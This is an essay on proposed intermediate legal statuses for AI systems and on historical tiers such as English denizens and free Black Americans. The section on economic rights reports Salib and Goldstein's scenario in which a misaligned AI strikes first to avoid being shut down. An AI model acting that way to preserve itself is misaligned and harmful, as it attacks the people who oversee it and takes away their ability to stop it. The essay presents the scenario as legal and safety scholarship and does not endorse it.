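# Intermediate Legal Statuses for AI and Their Effects on Human Protections

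## Legal statuses between person and thing

An intermediate legal status carries some, but not all, of the rights, powers and duties of a full legal person or citizen. Lawyers and legislators have proposed such a status for some artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that wherever the law has ruled on AI systems, it classes them as objects, in the same broad category as cars and pet dogs. An object cannot hold a copyright or owe damages, so when one causes harm, a court looks for a human being or a company to hold liable.

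Intermediate legal statuses are old. English kings made some foreigners denizens, with part of a subject's rights. Courts have placed people under guardians as wards, and legislatures have created companies and passed laws against cruelty to animals. A spillover is a change in the protections of people outside a status, caused by the creation or use of that status. Spillovers can be gains or losses. For example, someone injured by a company gains the ability to sue the company itself, without having to find each of its members. To judge whether an AI status would reduce people's protections or add to them, we mostly need to understand how earlier statuses worked.

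### Persons, rights and powers

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights, duties or both. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) observes that most legal systems recognise two forms. A natural person is a human being, whom the law recognises as a person from birth. A juridical person is a non-human entity, such as a company, a university or a state, to which the law grants personhood. In this legal sense, "person" does not imply a mind. In an example from *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023), a woman named Mary sets up a one-person company for her veterinary practice. She can then sign contracts and take on debts either as "Mary", a natural person, or as "Mary Inc.", a juridical person.

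The term "natural person" can mislead, since the personhood of human beings also depends on law. Legal systems denied much of it to slaves and took parts of it from prisoners under the old punishment of civil death. Modern human rights law forbids both practices, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to recognition as a person before the law.

Lawyers also use the word "right" for several different things. The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld separated them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* sets out the scheme that most writers now follow. A right in the strict sense, or claim, is something that another person owes the holder, such as a landowner's right that strangers keep off the land. A duty is the other side of a claim, as when a contracted decorator must paint the customer's house. A power is the ability to change legal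 positions, for example by making a will. An immunity is protection from somebody else's power. For example, your neighbour cannot transfer the title to your house.

Hohfeld also identified the liberty, which is the absence of a duty. In Kurki's example, Jane may look at her neighbour's garden from her own house, but the neighbour may put up a tall fence to block her view. A liberty alone therefore gives little protection, and most of the freedoms that people value combine several legal positions. According to the encyclopedia, freedom of speech combines a liberty to speak or stay silent with claims against censure and an immunity that stops the legislature from removing that liberty and those claims.

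These distinctions matter because people can lose one element and keep the others. A person under guardianship may still own a house and have a valid claim against trespassers, but have no power to sell it. A group may have every ordinary right and lack only the immunity, so a vote could take those rights away.

### All or nothing, or a bundle

Most lawyers learn the view that an entity either is a legal person or is not. Kurki calls this the Orthodox View and finds several versions. One counts as a person anything that holds a legal right or bears a legal duty, while a stricter one requires both. A third, common in continental Europe, treats personhood as the capacity to hold rights, a precondition for holding any. All three usually accompany a division of the world into persons and things, with nothing between them. Alexander and colleagues quote a New York judge who said in a 2015 chimpanzee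 case that there is "no 'in-between' position of personhood".

Alexander and colleagues trace this division to ancient Rome. Kurki thinks this is probably a misreading. The Roman jurist Gaius arranged his textbook under persons, things and actions, but he discussed slaves under both persons and things, which would make no sense if the headings excluded each other. Kurki credits the strict division to later scholars, from the Renaissance humanists to Savigny in nineteenth-century Germany. If Kurki is right, the strict division is a product of modern legal theory and can't be defended on the grounds that it is ancient.

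There are stronger objections to the Orthodox View, which defines legal persons by their rights and duties, than its pedigree. Slaves in the United States before the Civil War were non-persons for most purposes, but criminal courts could convict them and they could appeal. If having any right or duty is enough for personhood, slaves were persons, a conclusion few of the view's supporters want to accept. Requiring both rights and duties excludes too much. A New York court used that version in 2014 to deny personhood to a chimpanzee because chimpanzees cannot bear duties, but newborn babies cannot bear them either.

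Whether an entity counts as a legal person also depends on how one defines a right. *Why Things Can Hold Rights* shows that two standard theories lead to conclusions most jurists would reject. The interest theory defines a right as someone else's duty that serves the holder's interests, so a foetus that the law protects from certain forms of abortion has rights and is already a person. The will theory defines a right as control over someone else's duty, so infants have no rights and are not persons.

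Kurki's own bundle theory treats legal personhood as a set of separable rights, powers and duties, which he calls incidents. He compares it to ownership, which lawyers also analyse as a bundle. A legal person holds many of the incidents but need not hold all of them, and an entity can hold a few without being a person.

Passive incidents are ways of being protected that require no skill from the holder. They include strong protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, and freedom from being owned. Others concern remedies: standing in court, recognition as the victim of a crime, and the capacity to suffer a harm for which the law will order compensation. Active incidents are ways of acting in law. They are the competence to manage one's own rights without a representative, for example by making contracts, and responsibility for one's crimes and the damage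 one causes. A competent adult has both kinds of incidents, while an infant has only the passive ones.

Children ordinarily move from partial to full legal status gradually. Under Finland's law on religious freedom, as Kurki describes it, custodians decide a young child's religious affiliation. From the age of 12, the child must consent in writing to any change. At 15, the child may join or leave a religious community with the custodians' consent, and an adult may do so without anyone's consent.

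The table applies some of these incidents to four cases. The river is the Whanganui in New Zealand, which became part of a legal person named Te Awa Tupua under the Parliament of New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* (2017). Te Awa Tupua acts only through an office of two people. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other.

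| Incident | Infant | Company | Dog | Whanganui River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life or existence | Strong | Weak: a court can dissolve it | Welfare laws only | Its office must protect its health and well-being |
| Can own property | Yes, in some countries through a trust | Yes | No, though some US states allow pet trusts | Yes, including parts of the riverbed |
| Cannot be property | Yes | No: its owners can sell it | No | In part: existing private rights in the river remain |
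| Can go to court | Through a representative | Yes | No | Through its office |
| Can make contracts | Only through a representative | Yes, through its staff | No | Through its office |
| Answers for harm | No | Yes | No: the owner answers | Yes, through its office |

No two columns match. A company is better able than an infant to act and answer for itself, but it is weak in the areas where the infant is strong. Describing both only as legal persons leaves out nearly everything a parent or creditor would want to know.

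Kurki admits that the bundle theory makes the boundaries of personhood vague and has to explain how holding rights differs from being a person. Alexander and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They distinguish two legal traditions. Fictional persons, such as companies, exist because the law creates them, and the law may dissolve them or set their rights aside when policy requires. Non-fictional persons, such as human beings, exist before the law recognises them, and their basic rights are not open to bargaining. Alexander and colleagues hold that these categories exclude each other and that hybrids are likely to fail. Their chief example is slavery, a "complicated hybrid category" whose contradictions ended in war. They do not treat rivers as a counterexample, because on their reading the legal person is a human organisation with duties concerning the river, and the river itself remains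 an object.

The argument is stronger as a warning than as a description. Slavery was a catastrophic hybrid, but it lasted a very long time, and its legal incoherence was not the main thing wrong with it. Alexander and colleagues also list the past status of children among the incoherent hybrids that later law corrected. The Finnish statute suggests that the law corrected children's status by designing a better partial status, not by abolishing partial status. Their argument is more convincing on durability. A legislature that grants a right for convenience can withdraw it for the same reason, and a law that mixed the two traditions might leave people unsure which sort of right they had.

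That worry bears on the most ambitious use of the bundle idea. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the choice between full human rights and mere thinghood. They would assemble a different bundle for each kind of AI system, such as "sanctionability without suffrage". Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused when its owner is out of reach. This much resembles Kurki's view. But Leibo and colleagues also treat every form of personhood, including human personhood, as a status that a community confers because it is useful. One can accept separable incidents for companies and machines without accepting that view of personhood. If human personhood also rests on usefulness, then people hold their protections on the same terms as a company holds its charter, and it becomes harder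 to say why nobody may unbundle them.

### Tiers below membership and tiers above property

Some intermediate statuses give human beings less than full membership. A denizen had some of a subject's rights, and a ward keeps rights but loses control of them to a guardian. Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, points out in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* that personhood has always had such gradations, and that American law has often drawn them out of "plain prejudice". Other intermediate statuses raise non-humans above property, or above having no legal existence at all. The company is the main example, and animal welfare law is a more modest one.

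An intermediate legal status for AI would belong in the same group as those of companies and animals. An AI system starts as an object in law, so a partial status would add to its position, whereas a partial status for a human being withholds something that other people have. When people are given less than full legal membership, they are usually the main losers. Since no people would hold an AI status, any human losers would be outsiders, such as customers, workers and accident victims.

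For this reason, the history of denizens and wards is only partly applicable to AI. It is good evidence of how officials and guardians behave once a lesser category is available to them, but poor evidence that AI systems are owed what those people were owed. Chesterman calls the analogy between human emancipation and the recognition of machines "powerful but perilous" because it risks trivialising what human rights achieved and overlooks the difference between feeling and its simulation. He accepts that a machine with demonstrable consciousness would change the argument. Even then, the argument would be about what the machine deserves, and the effect on people's protections would remain a separate question.

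### Testing for spillover

An intermediate legal status can affect people's protections in several ways. A government can move people who would otherwise have full status into a lower one. A guardian can gain control over the person they are supposed to protect. An organisation can claim rights that legislators wrote with human beings in mind. An entity with few assets can cause harm and leave the victim to bear the loss. A newly protected interest, such as an animal's or a river's, can limit what people are free to do. Comparing human beings with animals or machines can change how people regard other human beings. An exclusion statute, which declares that AI systems cannot be legal persons, can keep responsibility with people or remove a legal form that some of them rely on.

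Each of these is plausible, which is not the same as having happened. A tier and a loss may occur together for many reasons, so every historical case has to face the same four questions:

1. Which protection did people lose or gain?
2. Would it have happened without the tier?
3. Was the tier the cause, or the vehicle of an aim already held?
4. Did ending the tier reverse the effect?

Hohfeld's distinctions first help make claims about rights specific enough to test. "People lost rights" is too vague, but a historian can check whether "people lost the power to sell their land." Claims about gains need the same precision. The Whanganui statute, for instance, gives the river representation in official decisions but does not limit existing private property rights unless it expressly says so. A landowner who complains of a loss would have to identify the right lost and the provision that removed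 it.

To estimate what would have happened without the intermediate status, researchers need to compare a country that had it with a neighbouring country that never did, or with the same country before the status was introduced. Good comparisons are scarce, so the answer will often be probable rather than certain.

Cause and vehicle are the hardest to tell apart. Kurki reproduces a passage by the legal philosopher John Finnis on *Dred Scott*, the 1857 case in which the US Supreme Court held that black Africans could never become citizens. Finnis argues that the judges' theory of who counts as a person kept arguments about injustice from having any force, which would make the legal category a cause. But he also writes that the court was persuaded by the founders' attitude "or professed to be persuaded", which leaves open that the judges had already decided to exclude black Americans and used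 the category as a vehicle. In that case, they might have found another vehicle without it. A vehicle can still matter if it makes the exclusion easier, wider or more respectable.

What happens after a tier ends helps to settle such cases, but is not enough by itself. If people soon recover a protection, the tier was probably suppressing it. If they do not, the loss may have had a deeper cause, or the tier may have created habits and institutions that outlasted it. A single political change may also have both ended the tier and restored the protection, in which case the recovery is weaker evidence that the tier caused the loss.

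## Partial legal statuses proposed for AI

These four questions can't yet be answered for any AI status, because none has operated in practice. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor's *AI as Legal Persons* identifies only one formal grant of personhood to a machine, Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of citizenship to the humanoid robot Sophia, and describes it as largely symbolic, with no concrete effect on rights. All other AI statuses are proposals, which differ in the incidents they would grant, who would hold them, and their purpose. Some are meant to ensure that accident victims are compensated, others to give dangerous systems a reason to cooperate or to protect systems that might be able to suffer.

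### Electronic persons

The European Parliament (2017) made the best-known proposal in a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study six ways of dealing with damage caused by robots. The sixth was to create, "in the long run", a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

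The status proposed in the resolution is little more than a duty to pay damages. The resolution lists no rights, but an AI cannot pay damages unless it can own property. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, raises this problem for any status made up only of obligations. If a central fund paid the damages instead, he argues, the scheme would resemble compulsory insurance, and the personality would be "a mere formality".

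*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes giving AI agents legal duties but no rights, so that developers design them to obey the law. The duties set a standard of conduct before any harm occurs, so it matters less that an agent has no money to pay damages.

Critics attacked the Parliament's idea at once. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that personhood for machines could shield the people who make and use them. For example, if a driverless car that is a legal person injures a pedestrian, its manufacturer can argue that the car should pay, even though the car owns nothing. Chesterman adds that the status would give companies an incentive to move risk onto electronic persons, even if it filled a real gap in the law. In 2018 AI experts and others sent the Commission an open letter opposing the proposal.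 Novelli and colleagues count 156 signatories and Alexander and colleagues count 285, probably because people kept signing it.

Ordinary companies also let investors limit their losses, and the law accepts this because it encourages investment. Novelli and colleagues doubt that this justification applies to AI systems. A company's members share a common venture, but it is harder to identify any joint activity among the people connected with an AI system.

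Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul de Hert, who support legal personality for AI, argue in the Free University of Brussels (VUB) blog post *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* that it would increase liability. According to Mocanu's *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2022), they reason that each branch of law could deal with AI under its own rules, and that an injured person would face one defendant instead of a chain of programmers, producers and operators around the world. Alexander and colleagues add that recognising AI as a legal person need not release existing persons from liability, since employers can still be liable for what their employees do.

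Supporters are right that a new legal status need not let manufacturers escape liability, since the statute can keep them liable. But personhood is then less necessary, because victims can already sue the manufacturer. If nobody else is liable, the machine needs funds to compensate victims, and insurance can provide them without making the machine a person.

The other five options on the Parliament's list needed no new legal person. Owners or producers would buy insurance, as car owners do, and a fund would pay where no insurance applied. A public register would link each robot to its fund, giving victims much of the simplicity that Papakonstantinou and de Hert want. One option would also have let manufacturers and owners limit their liability if they paid into a fund or jointly bought insurance. Companies can therefore limit their liability even if the law refuses AI personhood.

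European policymakers soon dropped the idea of legal personality for AI. In November 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission recommended keeping responsibility with people and companies and requiring insurance for high-risk systems. It also recommended that operators keep logs and bear the burden of proof if the logs were missing. The following October, the European Parliament adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In it, Parliament declared legal personality for AI systems "not necessary" because harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It preferred to hold liable everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk.

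In a separate resolution on intellectual property, the European Parliament opposed legal personality for AI because it could reduce the motivation of human creators. This spillover argument is fairly specific, since it identifies a group of people who would not hold the status but might be harmed by it. However, Parliament's concern about motivation is not yet evidence of harm.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which formed part of the alternative to electronic persons. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after disagreement among member states and resistance from industry. The EU's AI Act and its revised law on defective products remain. The withdrawal weakens the claim that other rules make legal personality unnecessary. It does little to revive the proposal for electronic persons, since governments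 that could not agree on a directive about claims against companies would still have to agree on how much money each robot must have. Baeyaert favours limited recognition of AI in particular contexts, with final liability always resting on human beings.

### Capacities added one at a time

In 2020, the German legal scholar Jan-Erik Schirmer proposed a legal status for AI that would avoid suggesting a whole package of rights, as the word "person" does. The status comes from German civil law, where it is called *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. Mocanu explains that German lawyers defined the concept in the 1930s as the status of a human being or an association that has legal capacity only under specific rules and otherwise has no rights or duties. Courts later applied it to the unborn and to the preliminary company, a business that its founders have set up but not yet registered.

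With partial legal capacity, lawmakers start from nothing and add a capacity only where the AI system's function requires it. Schirmer thinks of AI systems as "sophisticated servants". A system that buys supplies for a factory, for example, might receive the capacity to conclude purchase contracts without raising the question of whether it may vote. Full personhood would instead give the system the complete set of rights by default, and lawmakers would have to justify each one they removed. If the system did a job, someone would have to explain why it should not also have workers' rights and constitutional rights.

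Mocanu records that partial legal capacity, "bent out of form", served in practice to disenfranchise Germany's Jewish population. The hostility behind that persecution did not come from a doctrine of civil law, so partial capacity looks more like a means of persecution than its cause. It was a convenient means because, when people have only the capacities that specific rules grant, officials can deny them rights by granting none, without having to repeal any. This makes a default of no capacities disastrous for human beings, although it is a sensible precaution with machines.

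Schirmer's precedents also fit AI imperfectly, because the unborn child and the preliminary company are on the way to full personhood and an AI system is not. The homeowners' association, another of Mocanu's examples, is a better comparison because it can have partial capacity permanently and for a limited purpose. But she points out that companies usually describe their purposes so broadly that nobody can successfully challenge an act as going beyond them. Developers might well describe an AI system's function just as broadly, and the limit on its capacities would then have little effect. Mocanu suggests public registers that list each system's purpose and the capacities it needs.

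She proposes a gradient theory of personhood. She accepts most of the bundle theory but criticises the vagueness that Kurki admits. If adding or removing one incident never determines whether an entity is a person, the point at which personhood begins looks arbitrary. She compares personhood to a colour model, in which different mixtures of the same components produce different shades. On this view, the kind of incident matters as well as the number, and an entity can be a person for one purpose and not for another.

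Mocanu describes these ideas as incipient, and they don't remove the difficulty she finds in the bundle theory, because a gradient has no obvious starting point for personhood either. It also does not determine which mixture a legislature should choose. In her account, lawmakers may add or remove most elements, but they cannot deprive human beings of their human rights. This exception, which comes from human rights law, is the most important part of her account for people, because without it a gradient would allow degrees of personhood among people too.

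### One right or a cluster

Some of the disagreement about AI personhood is over what "personhood" means. Novelli and colleagues describe a singularist view, in which having a single right or duty is enough to make an entity a legal person, as in the loosest version of the Orthodox View. They also describe a cluster view, which resembles Kurki's bundle theory and takes the set of legal roles held by an adult human being as the standard case.

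Two legislators could therefore vote for the same AI statute and disagree about whether they had created a person. Before voting, a singularist would ask whether an AI system has the feature that justifies one particular right. For example, sentience, the ability to have experiences such as pain, might justify protection from mistreatment. A supporter of the cluster view would ask which existing package the system should resemble, such as a child's, which would mainly protect it, or a company's, which would mainly let it act.

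Novelli and colleagues also claim that scholars have discussed broad packages of rights when optimistic about technology, and single rights when sceptical. The early 1980s partly fit this pattern. Most writers then asked narrow questions, such as whether a computer could be an author, but Marshal Willick was already imagining "partial personality" for computers, which he compared to the position of enslaved people. The most recent period fits less well. Interest in AI personhood grew after 2017, and generative AI arrived as it grew, yet scholars became more pessimistic about broad personhood. Novelli and colleagues attribute this largely to criticism of policy proposals, so politics seems to have shaped the debate at least as much as technology.

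Novelli and colleagues expect any new status to come from legislatures rather than judges. Nadia Banteka's study of American decisions on artificial entities found that the condition courts cited most often for personhood was a basis in statute, at 45%. The ability to sue and be sued came second, at 15%, but this condition is circular because personhood normally confers that ability. If Novelli and colleagues are right, lawmakers will be able to specify the rights, duties and other legal effects of an AI status one by one, and will be responsible for any they omit.

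### Economic rights as a safety measure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein seek to prevent violent conflict between people and future AI systems that can carry out long-term plans and whose goals differ from ours. If people can shut such a system down whenever they like, and it can't own anything or enforce promises, its best option may be to attack before anyone shuts it down. People who expect an attack have a reason to disable the system first.

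Salib and Goldstein model conflict between people and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose changing the payoffs by giving AI systems three rights that companies already have, which are the rights to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful harm). People and AI systems could then make many small exchanges that benefit both. As the expected value of future exchanges grew, each side would have more to lose from a fight. They think a right against needless harm, like the one many animals have, would do little to change these incentives.

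The sole purpose of the status under this proposal is to protect people better. Salib and Goldstein need the AI system itself to benefit from the contract, or it would have nothing to lose. Chesterman observes that trading algorithms already conclude binding agreements without being persons. This is the usual reply to contract rights for AI, but it does not defeat the proposal, because those algorithms contract on behalf of people and companies.

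There is a little practical experience with the idea. Alexander and colleagues describe a pilot by Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish (2025), who offered financial incentives to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and donated money to a charity of its "choosing". Alexander and colleagues suggest that such offers would be more dependable if Claude could hold assets in its own name. The pilot shows that people can make and honor such offers without any change in the law, but not how a system strong enough to resist its developers would behave.

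The main weakness is that the game assumes an AI system values what people can offer and cannot simply take it. Unless both are true, the system has no reason to keep trading. Chesterman points out that legal sanctions depend on a state's ability to compel obedience, and that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people in almost every field, might evade any constraint. Contract rights could therefore help most with systems of intermediate power and least with the systems people have most reason to fear.

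Making these rights credible also conflicts with keeping them safe. An AI system has little reason to rely on property that a legislature could confiscate next year, and Alexander and colleagues conclude that AI systems would prefer rights that nobody can take away. But people would find it much harder to withdraw such rights if the arrangement went wrong. Alexander and colleagues answer that courts already balance one person's rights against another's, and that people could pause an AI system without permanently harming it. A developer could then stop a dangerous system without violating its right to continued existence.

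### Protection without powers

A more modest tier would protect AI systems without giving them power to act in law. The argument for it starts from the possibility that some are or will become sentient. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, argues that there is a realistic possibility of conscious or robustly agentic AI systems in the near future. As a precaution, it urges AI companies to assess their systems for signs of consciousness and robust agency and to prepare policies for treating them with appropriate moral concern, but it does not draft a statute.

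Animal welfare law could serve as a model for protecting AI systems without making them legal persons. Alexander and colleagues note that the law protects animals from cruelty while classing them as objects, and they think legislators could handle the welfare of present AI systems in the same way. The system would not own property or sign contracts. Its owner or developer would have duties about how to treat it, and would still be liable for any damage it did.

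The objection of Bryson, Diamantis and Grant therefore does not apply here, because nobody gains a new defendant to shift liability onto. The dispute is about whether there is anything to protect. Chesterman wrote in January 2026 that no AI system had shown evidence of consciousness. He warns against the "android fallacy", which is attributing moral agency to a machine because it behaves socially. People do attribute feelings to machines that have eyes, voices or names. Long and his co-authors can reply that they never claimed certainty. If there is a realistic chance that AI systems can suffer, the lack of proof does not settle how carefully people should act.

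Following a proposal by the robotics scholar Kate Darling, Chesterman suggests that legislators could forbid the wanton destruction of social robots, which are machines built for companionship or care. Such a law would protect people's feelings, so it would not depend on whether robots have feelings.

### Company-style personhood or legal identity

Alexander and colleagues consider most of these proposals hybrids. Their November 2025 paper judges each option by legal coherence, meaning whether the law's rules make sense together. They would keep treating present AI systems as objects, but they tentatively prefer legal identity for some future systems that closely resemble human beings. The United Nations uses "legal identity" for the official recognition of an individual, usually through birth registration. This recognition gives access to basic rights such as life and freedom from slavery.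 An AI system would receive an "existence certificate" instead of a birth certificate.

Alexander and colleagues think company-style personhood would be the wrong tool for AI systems such as robot companions. The legal person would be an organisation set up around the AI system, while the system remained an object with no right to control that organisation. The organisation would also lack some rights that only natural persons hold, such as liberty. Alexander and colleagues expect that people will one day want to marry or free their robot companions, and company-style personhood would not allow either.

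Alexander and colleagues reject hybrids because they argue that personhood is not a social role, like a knighthood, that an authority can confer on anyone it likes. In their view, either a being is a person in its own right, or the law appoints people to act for it. This objection applies directly to electronic persons and to Schirmer's partial capacity. Yet they concede that company-style personhood could achieve nearly everything those proposals are meant to achieve, except making the machine itself the holder of the rights and duties. Lawmakers are already exploring that route in a Delaware draft bill of June 2026, which would create a type of company managed by an AI agent. It hardly matters to an accident victim whether the machine or an organisation around it owes compensation, as long as there is money to pay it.

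The paper makes a broader historical claim that vague statuses weakened whole legal systems, and that AI could reopen the same questions. Its first example is Rome, where owners increasingly used slaves to run businesses. Early Roman law did not allow anyone to sue a slave, which caused trouble for owners who wanted to delegate their affairs. Alexander and colleagues write that the effort to make the law consistent "arguably" led to reforms that "may have contributed" to the end of slavery. On that account, the incoherence helped enslaved people, and a more coherent law of slavery might have been harder to reform.

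In the United States, the double status of slaves complicated the counting of state populations for representation and put the laws of free and slave states in conflict. The *Dred Scott* ruling denied citizenship to black Americans, some of whom had been voting in free states for years. Alexander and colleagues say this arguably added to the confusion and contributed to the Civil War. These legal conflicts were real, but the paper does not separate the effects of a vague category from those of slavery itself. Americans would have quarreled over whether human beings could be property even under a clearer classification.

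Canada provides the clearest case of harm from a partial legal status. Women could vote in federal elections from 1918, but the constitution did not count them as persons who could sit in the Senate. The *Persons* case of 1929 changed that classification and so removed the bar. This example shows harm only to the people who held the partial status, not to anyone outside it, and eleven years of inconsistency about the Senate does not amount to a weakened legal system.

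The evidence is thinnest on labour. Alexander and colleagues say that treating future AI systems as objects raises questions about indentured servitude and about the rights of people in a society with AI workers. That free workers lose out when others have a lesser status is a reasonable hypothesis, but it still needs a supporting case. None of their three examples concerns free workers who lost wages, bargaining power or legal protection in this way. Their concern is also about treating AI as property, so it is not an argument against intermediate statuses as such.

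### Possible, but not yet desirable

Chesterman argues that most legal systems could give AI systems some form of legal personality, but that none has to and, at present, all should refrain. He reasons that existing law can deal with the near-term problems if governments require traceable code, strict oversight and financial security against harm. Creating a new kind of legal person would add another party to blame but no more money to pay for the harm.

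He does not treat this as permanent, and outlines four options. States could reserve legal personality for human beings and their institutions. They could ban self-aware or self-replicating machines. They could recognise AI systems as agents that act for people but never in their own name, so that liability always traces back to someone. Or they could coordinate through an international charter, so that no country destabilises the law by acting alone.

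Agency without personhood is the closest of the four options to an intermediate status, and it grants the least. It would suit most commercial uses of AI. It would not satisfy Salib and Goldstein, whose argument requires the system to have something of its own, and it would do nothing to protect a system that could suffer. A precautionary law protecting such a system would have to come before the proof of consciousness that Chesterman is waiting for.

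The table sets the proposals against the main incidents each would grant to the AI system, or to an organisation set up around it.

| Proposal | Own property | Make contracts | Go to court | Answer for harm | Protection of welfare or existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons (European Parliament) | Implied, not stated | Possibly | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Duties without rights (O'Keefe and co-authors) | No | No | No | Has duties, but no assets of its own | No |
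| Partial legal capacity (Schirmer) | If its function requires it | If its function requires it | If its function requires it | If its function requires it | No |
| Gradient personhood (Mocanu) | Varies with purpose | Varies with purpose | Varies with purpose | Varies with purpose | Varies with purpose |
| Economic rights (Salib and Goldstein) | Yes | Yes | Yes, including tort claims | At least for broken contracts | Only through its own lawsuits |
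| Welfare protection on the animal model | No | No | No | No: the owner or developer answers | Yes |
| Company-style personhood | Yes, through the organisation | Yes, through the organisation | Yes, through the organisation | Yes, through the organisation | No: a court can dissolve the organisation |
| Legal identity (Alexander and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and makers can remain liable | Yes, as a basic right |
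| Agency without personhood (Chesterman) | No | Only on behalf of people | No | No: the people it acts for answer | No |

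## People placed in a lower tier: denizens, colonial nationals and dependent contractors

An intermediate legal status can harm people it was not designed for. Once a legislature or court has created the tier, a government or employer may save money or keep power by placing people in it who would otherwise have had full status, or a good claim to it. People reclassified in this way are left to contest the decision at their own expense.

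The same intermediate category can leave some of its members with fewer rights than they had before and others with more. A foreigner with few rights gains by becoming a denizen, and a contractor with no sick pay gains from a category that provides some.

### English denizens

English monarchs made foreigners denizens by letters patent, which are public written grants from the Crown. In a passage included in The Founders' Constitution's *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 4 (Citizenship)*, William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century judge who wrote the standard account of English law, described a denizen as "in a kind of middle state" between an alien and a natural-born subject. Unlike an alien, a denizen could buy land or receive it under a will. But he could not inherit land, because his claim would have to pass through a parent, and an alien parent had no "inheritable blood". For the same reason,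 his children could inherit from him only if they were born after the grant. Denizens also still paid the higher customs duties that aliens owed.

Parliament could give a foreigner almost all the rights of a subject by passing a naturalisation act. From 1610, applicants had to take the Christian sacrament, which excluded Jews. Denization, which was granted by letters patent, had no such condition, so it was the best status a Jewish immigrant could get.

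The Act of Settlement of 1701 barred people born outside the king's dominions, unless their parents were English, from the Privy Council, both Houses of Parliament and any civil or military office of trust, and from receiving land from the Crown. The ban applied to naturalised foreigners as well as denizens, so the middle tier did not cause this loss of rights. The statute excluded people by place of birth, and Parliament's aim was to stop a foreign-born king from rewarding foreign favourites, as William III had rewarded Dutch ones.

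English denization was therefore mostly a gain for the aliens who received it through letters patent. It left little room for moving subjects into a lower tier, because letters patent could not turn a natural-born subject into a denizen.

### Free Black Americans as denizens

The word "denizen" came to America with English law. In 1803 the Virginia judge St George Tucker, in a note on *Article 4, Section 2, Clause 1* of the US Constitution, supposed that each state could still make aliens its own denizens. A denizen could hold land in that state but would remain an alien in all the others.

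American officials later applied the term "denizen" to people who were not foreigners. A federal law of 1841 let settlers on public land buy it at a low fixed price before it went to auction, a right called pre-emption. Settlers had to be citizens or have declared that they intended to become citizens. In 1843 Attorney General Hugh Legaré, a South Carolinian, advised on whether a free Black man qualified. Legaré declined to decide whether the man was a citizen in the full sense. He reasoned that Congress had meant to exclude aliens, and that a free Black American was not an alien but had the civil status of a denizen. He therefore concluded that the man could claim the land.

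The opinion gave free Black Americans access to a valuable right that a stricter reading of "citizen" would have denied them. It also gave the government a respectable way to describe native-born people whom it did not want to call citizens. English denizenship raised the status of people born abroad, but free Black Americans were born in the country and would have been citizens under the rule that applied to white Americans.

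Even so, the category did not create the exclusion. In 1821 an earlier attorney general, William Wirt, had advised that free Black Virginians were not citizens for the purpose of commanding ships, without calling them denizens. Nor was the category the only way to grant land. According to a Civil War record in *Today in History*, Wirt upheld the claims of Black veterans of the War of 1812 to the land that Congress had promised its soldiers. Denizenship was the means Legaré used in 1843 to confer a benefit.

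The benefit did not last. In 1859, two years after *Dred Scott*, a lawyer for a group of Black residents of Pittsburgh who hoped to settle in the West asked the General Land Office whether they could claim land under the 1841 law. The office replied that under its "now settled ruling" they were not citizens and had no such right, in a letter that appears in The Liberator Files' *Negroes Excluded From The Public Lands*. Congress had not changed the condition in the statute. In Hohfeld's terms, Legaré had recognised a power to acquire land but no immunity against officials who read the law differently.

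Not every court followed *Dred Scott*. Maine's constitution gave the vote to male citizens of the United States, and in 1857 legislators asked the state's highest judges whether this included free Black men. In the Maine Legislature's *Opinions of Justices*, the judges considered residents born in Maine and in other states, and most concluded that Black men could vote.

The federal government changed its position in 1862. Treasury Secretary Salmon Chase had asked whether a Black man could command a ship in the coastal trade, a job that the law reserved for citizens. In *Opinion of Attorney General Bates on Citizenship*, Bates restated the question as whether "the sole fact that he is a colored, and not a white man" prevented someone from being a citizen. He answered that it did not, and that a free person born in the country was a citizen. He also separated citizenship from the right to vote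 or hold office, noting that women and children were citizens but had neither right. Officials could now recognize Black people as citizens while still opposing Black suffrage, which removed much of the reason for a middle category such as denizen.

Bates's opinion was no more secure than Legaré's, since another attorney general could have reversed it. The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 granted citizenship to all persons born in the United States and subject to its jurisdiction, and neither Congress nor a later official could undo this by ordinary means. The amendment did not cover most members of Native nations, who remained under a federal power that courts hardly checked.

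Closing the denizen tier restored Black Americans' ability to claim public land, now as citizens, but it did not end racial exclusion. By the early twentieth century, Southern states had taken the vote from most Black men and segregated Black people by law, even though they were citizens. The denizen category had made one kind of exclusion easier to defend, but the exclusion did not depend on it.

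### Nationals who are not citizens

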